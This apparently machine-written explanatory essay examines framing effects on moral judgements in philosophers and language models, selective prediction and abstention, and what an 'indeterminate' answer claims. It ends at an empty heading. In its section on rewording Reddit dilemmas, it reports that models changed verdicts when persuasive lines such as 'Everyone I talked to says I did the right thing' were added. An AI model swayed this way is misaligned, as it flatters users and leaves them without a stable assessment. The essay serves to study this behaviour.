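# Training AI models to answer "indeterminate" or abstain on moral questions whose answers change with framing

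## Moral questions whose answers change with wording, and the option not to answer

In a scenario adapted from one that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and somebody has to choose between two programs to fight it. Under Program A, 200 people will be saved. Under Program B, there is a one-in-four chance that all 800 will be saved and a three-in-four chance that none will. Most people who read this version prefer Program A. A second version describes the same programs in terms of deaths. Under Program A, 600 people will die, and under Program B, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that all 800 will. Most people who read the second version prefer Program B, although the outcomes and odds are identical.

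Psychologists call such a shift a framing effect. It now matters in artificial intelligence because people ask moral questions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers train those models on human writing and human ratings. A model that learns from answers to both versions of the disease question learns from people who contradict one another even though only the wording differs. One response is to let the model say that the question is indeterminate, or decline to answer, instead of taking a side.

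An *item* is one moral question or scenario posed to a person or a model. A *frame* is one way of presenting an item (its wording, narrator, place in a sequence, or answer format) that should leave the morally relevant facts unchanged. A *verdict* is a definite moral answer, such as "wrong", "permissible" or, in the disease item, "choose Program A".

### Framing and order effects in trained philosophers

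The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested twice whether framing effects are weaker in people who think about moral puzzles for a living. For the second test, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read a disease scenario and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, one in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording.

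Of the philosophers, 32% chose the risky program under "saved" and 79% chose it under "die" in the first scenario they saw. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. Different people read the two wordings, so these figures don't show anyone changing their mind. But the wordings were assigned at random, so the 47-point gap implies that at least roughly 47 in every 100 philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other wording.

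The same participants also judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch version, someone can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push version, someone can shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when participants read it first and 4.2 when they read it after another trolley case, which moved the average from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first.

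Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several conditions under which expertise might reduce these effects. They asked half the participants to consider different ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Median response times on the trolley cases about doubled, but neither the order effects nor the framing effects shrank. Philosophers who said they already held a stable opinion on the issue were no less affected than the rest. Professors who specialised in ethics seemed, if anything, slightly more affected. Depending on order, the share who rated the paired trolley cases alike ranged from 26% to 56% among the specialists and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers, though there were only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The result on self-reported stability is discouraging for anyone hoping to find the unstable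 questions by asking people (or models) how settled their views are.

The first test, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's (2012) *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, varied only the order of the scenarios and had already found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios concerned double effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck (whether a careless driver who happens to kill someone is more to blame than one who hits a tree). Order also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers endorsed. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who read Push first. The 2015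 experiment found no detectable difference (59% and 62%), so the evidence that order affects verdicts on cases is much firmer than the evidence that it affects endorsement of general principles.

The two wordings may differ in more than frame. Mandel argued in 2014 that readers may naturally take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "will die" to mean at least that many deaths. On that reading the wordings describe different prospects, and it makes sense to prefer the safe program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the scenario that participants read second, where the wording was the same. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved towards those given under the opposite wording, as if the first scenario had acted as an anchor.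 Schwitzgebel and Cushman also point out that experts, who know the numbers are exact, should have shown a smaller effect but did not. The reply seems strong against Mandel's reading, but they leave open that some other rational explanation exists. So someone has to judge, for each pair of versions, whether they differ only in frame, and defend that judgement.

Not every change of wording matters. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a later, preregistered experiment that tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five scenarios with five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make loud noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a lone fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that he should make the noises, with the result described as either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording had a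 statistically significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers, and even the effect on laypeople would not remain significant after correcting for testing several scenarios. Only the disease-type scenario had a clear effect on philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict without empirical testing where expertise will protect a judgement.

### What a learning system can do with such answers

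If a developer trains a model to predict human verdicts from the text of many items, and nothing else constrains it, the model can learn the framing effect too. It will then favour Program A for one user and Program B for another who faces the same decision described differently. There are three ways to get the same answer in both frames, and each requires the developer to give something up.

The model can average the answers across the two wordings. If half the training examples use each wording, the philosophers' answers above give Program B, the risky one, a narrow majority of 55.5%. If nine in ten examples use "saved", its share falls to about 37% and Program A wins. The result flips when the "die" wording falls below about 38% of the examples. The averaged verdict therefore depends on how often each wording appears in the data, which has no bearing on what anyone ought to do about the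 disease. More data with the same mixture would make the model more confident in the average, but the average would be no better justified.

The developer can instead treat one frame as the correct one and use only its answers. This is sometimes justified, for instance if one wording misleads readers about the numbers. Otherwise, the developer has settled the moral question by choosing a wording, and the model will give that frame's answer with the full confidence implied by 79% or 68% agreement.

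The remaining option is for the model to answer "indeterminate" or abstain instead of giving either verdict. This avoids presenting a verdict that depends on wording as a moral conclusion, but the person asking still has to choose a program without the model's answer.

### The reject option

Engineers met a simpler form of this problem long before language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow was working on machines that read printed characters. Noise in the signal from the read head made some characters so unclear that any guess was likely to be wrong. Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and gave separate weights to a correct reading, a misreading and a rejection, where the machine names no character. If a misreading is much worse than a rejection, a machine that sometimes rejects does better overall than one that always guesses. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error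 and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed that the optimum rule is to name the most probable character only when its probability is above a threshold set by the weights. It also gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

Researchers now usually call the idea *selective prediction*. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) set out its general form in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* before applying it to forecasts. A predictor $f$ produces an answer for every input $x$, and a selection function $s$ determines whether the user receives it. The system releases the answer $f(x)$ when $s(x)$ is 1 and withholds it, which is called *abstention*, when $s(x)$ is 0. Two numbers describe how such a system performs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that it answers, $P[s(X)=1]$. *Selective risk* is its average loss on those inputs, $E[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid s(X)=1]$,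 where $\ell$ measures how bad the answer $f(X)$ is when the correct one is $Y$. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

Say a model faces 100 items, answers 80 and gets 8 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since a model that answers a single easy item correctly has a selective risk of zero and a coverage of 1%. Judging whether the model abstained on the right items also requires knowing what it would have answered on the other 20. If it would have got 8 of them wrong too, abstaining cut the error rate from 16% to 10% but also discarded 12 correct answers. Withholding 20 items at random would have left the error rate at about 16%. Inácio and colleagues therefore compare their method with random rejection at one extreme and, at the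 other, with an oracle that has access to the true errors and rejects the worst cases first.

All of this comes from tasks whose answers someone can check. A person can look at the printed page to see which character is there, and a forecaster can wait for the outcome. The disease item has no answer that anyone can check, so "wrong" can only mean that the model disagrees with a label people chose. Any doubt about the labels therefore carries over to the measure, and two teams that label the same items differently will compute different selective risks from identical outputs.

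### Verdict, "indeterminate" and abstention

When a character-recognition machine declines to read a smudged character, the character may still be an 8 or a 3. Similarly, a model can abstain on a moral question without implying that the question has no answer. Much of the confusion about moral abstention comes from missing this distinction, because in ordinary speech people sometimes use "there's no answer to that" and "I'd rather not answer that" interchangeably.

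Suppose someone asks a model whether Program A is the right choice. The model could give a verdict, such as "Yes." It could say "Nothing settles which program is right," which means the question is *indeterminate*, and that claim may be false. Or it could abstain by saying "I won't take a side on this," which leaves open whether an answer exists. If a philosopher produced a decisive argument for Program A tomorrow, the claim of indeterminacy would turn out to have been mistaken, while the abstention would only have been unhelpful. Low confidence can be reason enough to abstain, but a claim of indeterminacy needs some basis in the question itself, and whether a framing effect provides that basis is a separate issue. Coverage counts only verdicts, so abstaining and claiming indeterminacy both lower it.

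Work on language models has mostly not drawn this distinction. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum that also includes expressions of uncertainty and conflicting conclusions. It lists five ways a model may abstain: saying that it cannot assist, disputing the query, laying out several perspectives without preferring any, answering cautiously with a disclaimer when it detects a risk, or declining to give a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. The first and last are plainly abstention in the narrow sense. Other replies are harder to classify. A reply that lays out several perspectives could be withholding a verdict or implying that there is none to give, and a cautious answer with a disclaimer may well contain a verdict. So may what the survey calls partial abstention, in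 which a model says that it cannot answer but suggests what the answer might be. On the disease item, that suggestion could change with the wording as much as any outright answer.

The survey's account of when a model should abstain fits unstable moral questions only loosely. Wen and colleagues separate reasons to abstain that lie in the query (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), in the model (its confidence is too low) and in human values. Under human values, they say that a system should abstain when someone asks for its personal opinions or values. Read strictly, this rule would stop a model from saying whether torturing someone for fun is wrong if the user asked for its opinion, just as it would stop the model from answering the disease item. Abstaining because of a framing effect depends on whether the model's answers change with wording, rather than on the type of question,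 so the model could still condemn torture.

Wen and colleagues' treatment of errors does carry over. They derive their measures from a table in which some questions are labelled "should abstain", and any answer to one of those counts as incorrect. The 8 errors in the example above could therefore include both wrong verdicts on clear items and verdicts on items labelled "should abstain". The coverage and the selective risk would be the same whatever the mix, although fixing the first kind of error requires better moral judgement and fixing the second requires abstaining more often.

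The survey also reports that abstention in language models is highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Its examples come mostly from attempts to bypass safety refusals, and it is uncertain how far they apply to moral puzzles. If they do apply, framing could affect whether a model answers instead of which answer it gives. For example, a model might decline to choose when the prompt says that 600 people will die, but recommend Program A when it says that 200 will be saved.

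## What the answer "indeterminate" claims

"Indeterminate" could mean four things as an answer to the disease item: no fact settles which program is better, the programs are exactly equally good, the model can't determine which is better, or the model is abstaining. If the developer doesn't specify which meaning to use, annotators who interpret the label differently will seem to agree when they choose it.

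The readings have different implications. If the programs are exactly equal, the comparison has a determinate answer. If the model doesn't know, or is only declining to say, one program may still be far better than the other.

### Dworkin: uncertainty is the default

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, imagined being unable to decide whether abortion is wicked. Some arguments and analogies make it seem wicked when he is in one mood, different ones make it seem not wicked when he is in another, and he has no stable sense of which set is better. Dworkin thought a great many philosophers would advise someone in this state to conclude that the question has no right answer. They treat indeterminacy as a modest default when neither side has made its case.

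Dworkin denied that "indeterminate" is a modest answer. "I am uncertain whether abortion is wicked" is consistent with there being an answer, while "it is neither true nor false that abortion is wicked" is not. Someone can claim to be uncertain just because they have found no set of arguments stronger than the others. To claim that the question is indeterminate, they need a reason to think that there are no good reasons on either side, and their own failure to find any doesn't supply one. Uncertainty is therefore the default, and indeterminacy is a third position that needs as much support as "wicked" or "not wicked".

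It doesn't need more support, though. Dworkin was willing to argue that Picasso was a greater artist than Braque. Asked about Picasso and Beethoven, he would deny both that either was greater and that they were exactly equal. He reasoned that an artist's achievement is a response to a particular tradition, so only rough comparisons make sense across traditions. He admitted that this wouldn't convince everyone and that he might change his mind. But it was still the right kind of reason, because it came from within the subject.

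In ethics, the reason for saying there is no answer has to be a moral one. Antigone, in Sophocles' play, buries her brother although the king has forbidden it. Utilitarians must think there is an answer to what she should have done, however hard it is to find, because it depends on which act (or rule) would have produced the most pleasure over pain. Anyone who says there is no answer has therefore rejected utilitarianism. Similarly, both programs in the disease item save 200 people on average, so someone who thinks only the expected number of survivors matters will say the programs are exactly equal. A developer who labels the item "indeterminate" disagrees with that person, perhaps without noticing.

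Dworkin extended the argument to disagreement between people. If one person thinks abortion is wicked, a second thinks it isn't and a third thinks the question is indeterminate, an onlooker needs as much reason to side with the third as with either of the others. Disagreement among annotators therefore doesn't by itself show that a question is indeterminate.

The distinction also affects what someone should do next. Dworkin's example is the Catholic Church's position that people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should still oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if a fetus were one. That argument can't persuade someone who is convinced the question has no answer. Similarly, a user who hears "I'm not sure" from a model has a reason to be careful and keep thinking, while a user who hears "nothing settles this" may do neither. The second reply therefore does more damage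 if the question does have an answer.

### Moral vagueness as a reason for indeterminacy

Writers on moral vagueness have the best reply to Dworkin. They can accept that indeterminacy needs a reason and give one that doesn't depend on a grand theory of morality. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a father, Darryl, watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. It is permissible for him to look away for one second but not for five minutes. It is hard to believe that some particular second in between, say the 32nd, makes looking away wrong. So some borderline lengths of time seem neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible. The reason for saying so is that they lie between clear cases on a scale, and nothing about the danger to the child singles out one point on it as the cutoff.

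Dworkin might not have accepted this. His earlier essay on law, *No Right Answer?*, rejects an argument that vagueness leaves some legal cases without a right answer. The reply also does not refute his main point. Schoenfield notes that there would be no moral vagueness if the true theory were a version of utilitarianism on which people must always maximise pleasure and it is never vague which outcome contains the most. Whether Darryl's 32 seconds are indeterminate therefore depends partly on which moral theory is true.

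Philosophers also dispute where the vagueness comes from, which affects what "indeterminate" would mean as an output. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty distinguishes three accounts. On a semantic account, people have never settled exactly which acts the word "permissible" covers. On an epistemic account, there is an exact cut-off but nobody can find it. On a metaphysical account, the facts themselves are unsettled. Schoenfield argues that if there is any moral vagueness, anyone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion has to accept the metaphysical account.

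Schoenfield argues by elimination. In her example, a couple agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible, and a linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". If the vagueness came from language, and small changes in usage could change what the word covers, the couple could answer their moral question by working through the data, which Schoenfield finds absurd. If small changes in usage make no difference, the vagueness would remain even if everyone agreed completely about how to apply the word, so language can't be its only source. The example also counts against the best-known epistemic account, in which the philosopher Timothy Williamson explains that nobody can know the exact cut-off for a word like "bald" because tiny changes in usage would move it. After raising objections to other epistemic accounts, Schoenfield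 concludes that the vagueness would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

Other philosophers dispute this. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) contains the objection that her example presupposes that linguistic data can resolve moral indeterminacies. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the epistemic account and argues that several recent arguments against it fail. If Hawthorne is right, there is an exact moment at which Darryl's looking away becomes wrong, and a model that answers that no fact settles the matter is mistaken. The answer "I'm not sure" is not mistaken on any of the three accounts, so developers can train a model to give it without waiting for philosophers to settle the dispute.

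The anthropologist's survey also resembles what developers do when they collect annotators' votes on whether an act is "permissible". Those votes are partly data about how people use the word. Schoenfield allows that other people's judgements might count as evidence about what is permissible, as testimony does, but she calls this contentious.

### "Equally good" and the small-improvement test

A model that says "both options are equally good" can look as if it has avoided taking sides. In fact it has made an exact claim, and one that is often hard to defend. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, makes this point in a short theoretical paper about questions whose stated facts don't fix an answer. One of his examples is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. A committee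 could score each student $i$, after putting grades and need on a common scale, as

$$V_\alpha(i) = \alpha \cdot \text{Grades}(i) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{Need}(i),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on grades. A high $\alpha$ favours A and a low one favours B. The two tie at exactly one value of $\alpha$, and nothing in the question picks out that value. "They are equally deserving" therefore depends on a very particular weighting that nobody has stated.

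The scholarship question also differs from an indeterminate one because it leaves out what the scholarship is for, which the committee may be able to explain. Venugopal recommends that a model ask for the missing criterion or answer conditionally ("if the scholarship rewards merit, choose A"). The disease item doesn't have this gap, at least not in the same way, because the person asking has supplied the numbers and wants to know how to weigh them.

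The Small Improvement Argument tests whether two things are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) illustrates it with dessert in *Hard Choices*. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. The pie then gets a dollop of whipped cream, which definitely improves it. If the two desserts had been equally tasty, the improved pie would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But the person may reasonably judge that it still isn't, in which case the original desserts weren't equally tasty.

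Let A⁺ be a slightly improved version of option A. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that A⁺ is better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. A⁺ isn't better than B, so A and B aren't equal. If A⁺ does turn out to be better than B, A and B could still be equal, but the test hasn't proved that they are.

In the disease item, an improved Program A⁺ could save 210 people for certain instead of 200. For someone who counts only expected survivors, A and B are equal at 200 each, and A⁺ is better than B by ten. Someone else may think that the certainty of saving some people and the chance of saving everyone both matter, and that neither A nor B is better. If they still think neither is better when they compare A⁺ with B, they can't consistently call A and B equal. For them, there is a range of numbers saved for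 certain at which neither program is better. The range has limits, because saving all 800 for certain is clearly better than B and saving nobody is clearly worse. For the person who counts only expected survivors, the range contains only the number 200.

If a model rates the two programs equally good, it should therefore rate A better if A saves one more person. Developers can test whether it does.

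When options fail the test for equality, philosophers disagree about what the failure shows. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the usual responses using comparisons such as Mozart and Michelangelo on creativity. Some philosophers say that one must be more creative or the two must be equal, even if nobody can tell. Others say that the two can't be compared at all. Still others say that it is indeterminate how they compare, because "better than" is vague. Chang proposes instead that the two may be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but by a fourth relation distinct from "better", "worse" and "equal".

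The test alone can't show which of these views is right, because someone who doesn't know whether A is better than B may not know whether A⁺ is better than B either. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that people have authority over some judgements, such as what tastes better to them right now, so ignorance can't explain those cases. For other judgements, she argues that people can sometimes be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. She adds that this certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are high. Nobody has that authority over which disease program is better, and hundreds of lives are at stake, so ignorance remains a serious explanation in that case.

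The test doesn't rule out vagueness either. Dougherty describes two artists, Clare and Dana, for whom it is vague who is better, and making Clare slightly more creative wouldn't settle it. Chang objects that indeterminacy would make hard choices too easy, because if it is indeterminate what someone should do, picking arbitrarily is always rational. Schoenfield's view counts against this. She thinks nobody loses sleep over whether an orange-red apple is red, but someone can lose sleep over whether an act is permissible even when the case is borderline.

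Parity and vagueness can probably share a label. Strictly speaking, options on a par are not indeterminate, because they stand in a definite relation. But Dworkin used "indeterminacy" broadly, for any denial of all the apparent answers, and his claim about Picasso and Beethoven would fit parity as well as vagueness. Either way, a user learns much the same thing, that neither option is better and a small advantage won't decide between them.

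### From unstable verdicts to indeterminacy

People who want to label frame-unstable items "indeterminate" need a reason to think that the instability means there is no answer. The argument for this has some force. Even trained philosophers' answers to the disease item depend on its wording, and neither wording seems more trustworthy than the other. If there were a fact about which program is better, careful and well-informed people should be able to find it, or at least one of the wordings should bring them closer to it. Neither happens, so perhaps there is no such fact.

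The step from "careful people don't settle on an answer" to "there is no answer" is the weak one. It depends on the assumption that moral truth can't lie beyond what careful people would agree on. Some philosophers believe that, but a framing experiment doesn't test claims about the nature of morality. Dworkin's bewildered thinker is in nearly the same position as a person whose verdict changes with wording, and Dworkin allows him to claim only uncertainty. If anything, the framing case gives weaker grounds for claiming that there is no answer. Dworkin's thinker has arguments on both sides, and someone might suspect that they balance. A person who switches because "die" has replaced "saved" has found no new consideration, unless the wording carries some evidence about the case.

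The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong drew a different conclusion from framing effects. He argued that they show moral intuitions are unreliable, so people need independent support before trusting one. This conclusion is about the people judging, and the moral question may still have an answer. Similarly, a bathroom scale that gives a different reading in each corner of the room is unreliable, but the person standing on it still has a definite weight.

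The framing effect in the disease item doesn't rule out a definite answer. If only expected survivors matter, for example, then the programs are exactly equal, which is a definite answer. The experimental results would be the same, because they record what people chose, not whether they chose well.

Vagueness doesn't fit the pattern especially well either. Some moral realists have used it to explain persistent moral disagreement. Dougherty reports Russ Shafer-Landau's objection that if an issue is vague, ideal judges should agree that it is vague. People shown a one-year-old cat, for example, soon agree that it is a borderline case of a kitten. If the disease item were borderline in the same way, well-informed people who saw both wordings should tend to say so. A developer could test this by showing people both versions. Agreement that neither program is better would be stronger evidence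 of indeterminacy than opposite verdicts from people who each saw one wording.

Even a theory that ties truth closely to people's judgements may not support the answer "indeterminate". Schoenfield discusses Diana Raffman's view of vague words, on which the truth of a statement about a borderline case depends largely on how the speaker sees the case at the time. Applied to moral words, this view would make "Program A is better" true when someone judges it so under the "saved" wording, and "Program B is better" true when they judge it so under the "die" wording. The person would then have given two correct verdicts in turn, which is not what "indeterminate" means. Moral realists also reject the view, because they deny that a moral judgement is correct just because someone made it.

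Instability is still evidence of indeterminacy if framing shifts verdicts more often on indeterminate questions than on others, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose one question in ten is indeterminate, and framing shifts the verdict on 80% of those questions and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, the verdict would shift on 80 indeterminate ones and 180 others. Only 31% of the unstable questions would then be indeterminate, and a model trained to answer "indeterminate" on all of them would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the real ones would have to be much more favourable before instability alone could justify the label.

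A filter that selects only questions whose answers change with framing can also miss indeterminate questions. Dworkin might still hold that neither Picasso nor Beethoven was greater however the question was worded, and people might all give the same stable, slightly arbitrary verdict on looking away for 32 seconds.

### How many labels to use

One extra output is enough if the developer's system does the same thing whatever the reason for withholding a verdict. For example, a system that passes every such question to a human reviewer doesn't need separate outputs for tied options and model uncertainty. The output should then be called something like "no verdict", which is accurate on all four readings. Calling it "indeterminate" adds a claim that the system doesn't use and usually can't support.

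The labels need to be separate when users act on them. "Tied" means that a coin flip is fine and that any small advantage should decide the matter. "Not sure" means that more thought or better advice might help, and that caution may be wise in the meantime. "Indeterminate" means that more thought of the same kind won't find a winner. Annotators need the distinction too. In *Indecision Modeling*, for example, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) found that people who choose to flip a coin between two patients don't always regard the patients as equal.

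Separate labels also matter when the system reuses them in later comparisons. Many systems store the merit of each option as a single number, $s$. If neither A nor B is better, the only way to record this is to set $s(A) = s(B)$. An improved version of A, $A^+$, must score higher than A, so $s(A^+) > s(A) = s(B)$. The system has turned "indeterminate" into "tied", and will recommend $A^+$ over B with no sign that the comparison was ever in doubt. Chang raises a similar problem for standard utility functions in economics. Developers can avoid the problem by storing the label for each pair of options alongside the scores, or by leaving indeterminate pairs out of the data used to fit the scores.

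"Tied" applies only to comparisons. When the question is whether one act is permissible, as with Darryl, there is no second option to equal it, so only "indeterminate" and "not sure" need to be separated. "Either program is permissible" is a verdict, as Dworkin points out about the same answer on abortion, because it contradicts both the claim that the act is required and the claim that it is forbidden. A model that gives this answer hasn't abstained, and the answer should count towards coverage.

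Someone may also have to act on a question that the model has labelled indeterminate. Dworkin imagines that Congress orders a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. If neither was greater, the officials in charge still have to decide what to do about the order, and they can consider things that had no bearing on artistic greatness, such as which statue would do more for public appreciation of the arts. Officials facing the disease are in a similar position. Even if nothing settles which program is better, adopting neither may be worse than adopting either one, and a model can say so without choosing between them.

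## Measuring which questions change answer with the framing

Someone who chooses Program A under one wording and Program B under another may have switched because of the wording. Or they may have been close to undecided and could have switched even if they had read the same wording twice. Asking each question once in each of two versions can't separate these explanations.

To separate framing effects from random variation, a developer writes several frames for each item and has people check that every frame keeps the morally relevant facts. The model first answers the original frame several times, in separate conversations so that it can't see its earlier answers. The share of verdicts that change between these repeats is the noise floor. The model then answers the other frames, and the share of verdicts that differ from the original one is the flip rate. If a model changes its answer to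 the disease item 10% of the time with the same wording and 12% of the time with new wording, the new wording has almost no effect. If the figures are 10% and 60%, the item is frame-unstable.

The same respondent has to answer the question under every framing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) that experiments in which different people read different versions can't, on their own, show how large framing effects are. Suppose a new wording moves 30% of people from answer A to answer B and another 30% from B to A. Groups that each read one version would have the same totals, even though 60% of people would change their answer with the wording.

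### How often people change their answers anyway

Human noise floors are sizable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, three times, 6–8 days apart. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8–20% of those participants switched between saying the agent should make the sacrifice and saying the agent should not.

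In their own tests, Boerstler and colleagues used a different kind of choice, showing participants pairs of fictional kidney patients and asking which one should get the only available kidney. The larger of two studies analyzed 52 people, who answered 60 questions a session for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided the participants, they did so 86–88% of the time. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

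These percentages measure how often an answer matches the person's usual one, so they need to be converted before they can serve as noise floors. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, two randomly chosen repeats of the question will get different answers about 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14$).

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), included 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to other pairs to estimate how much weight that person gave features such as waiting time and dependents. Choices were less stable when those weights gave the two patients similar scores. Slow answers tended to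 be less stable than quick ones, so carelessness probably isn't the main cause.

The noise floor varies by question and is highest on close calls. An average over all questions will be too high for the easy ones and too low for the close calls, which are the ones that matter for building an indeterminate class.

Retests of people are also harder to interpret for two reasons. First, both kidney studies changed the left–right position of the patients and the order of their features each time, to stop people recognising a pair, so some of the measured noise could be an order effect. Second, a person who changes their answer may have reconsidered the question. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants began explaining why a patient's characteristic mattered and changed their minds about whether it did. Rehren, in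 *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that reasons could not easily explain the changes he observed, so people may reconsider mostly when asked to explain their answers. Language models are easier to test in both respects because a developer can give a model exactly the same text in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of having seen it.

### Rewording everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) applied most of this procedure to 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The four verdicts are that the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, or no one is. A fifth answer is that the post leaves out information needed to judge.

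Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 new versions of each post. Three made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view: one turned the post into a first-person dilemma with no sign that it came from Reddit, and the other retold it neutrally in the third person. The other six added a persuasive line, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Four other models judged each original three times and each new version once. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict on the original.

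| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive lines | Originals without three matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Retelling the dilemmas in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and rewriting them in the first person flipped 21.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but changed with the point of view. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, so the differences between kinds of frame probably matter more now than the exact rates.

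Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits are largely within it. That comparison makes the models look more stable than they are, because an original counts as noisy if any of its three verdicts differs from the others, while a new version has only one verdict that could differ. If each original has only two possible verdicts, the chance that one more reading of it would depart from the most common verdict is between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the last column. The comparable floor is then roughly 3–5.5% on average. Surface edits probably do change some verdicts, though not many. The point-of-view rate is far above the floor on either measure.

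The point of view may not account for all of the 24.3%, because the prompts in the paper's appendix show that the question and the answer labels changed too. For the original posts, models used the forum's abbreviations to say whether the poster was "the asshole". For the first-person versions, they chose between labels such as "At_Fault" and "Not_At_Fault". These are slightly different questions, since someone can behave like an asshole without being at fault for the conflict. The paper doesn't report a test of the original posts with the new labels, which would have shown how much the labels contributed.

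The flip rate also depends on how fine-grained the answer categories are. Of all the flips, 42% didn't change whether the narrator was at fault, such as those from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault". A developer who only wants to know whether the narrator did something wrong would not count these flips. Excluding them affects some models more than others, since they made up 72% of GPT-4.1's flips but only 22% of Qwen's.

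### Whether repeated answers can replace reframing

Writing and checking frames is expensive, so it would be convenient if a model's hesitation on the original wording showed which items were frame-unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 200 posts by collecting 15 answers to each original and computing the normalised entropy of the verdicts,

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{v} s_v \ln s_v}{\ln 5},$$

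where $s_v$ is the share of the answers that gave verdict $v$, and the 5 counts the verdicts a model could choose from. $H$ is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the five. Twelve answers of "other party at fault" and three of "no one at fault" give about 0.31.

Items with higher entropy did flip more often, but the paper gives two sets of correlations. The abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, and the body gives 0.23 to 0.49. The body's figures are preferable because the text explains how they avoid an obvious error. That analysis measures flips against the first answer and calculates entropy from the other 14. If the first answer were also included in the entropy, an odd first answer would raise both the entropy and the flip rate.

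A correlation of 0.23 to 0.49 means entropy accounts for about 5–24% of the variation in flip rates. GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models, had the weakest correlation. It gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the originals, but changed 17.2% of its verdicts when the point of view changed. Repeating a question can help a developer decide which items to reframe first, but it will miss many items on which the model answers consistently until the wording changes.

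### Changing the format of the question

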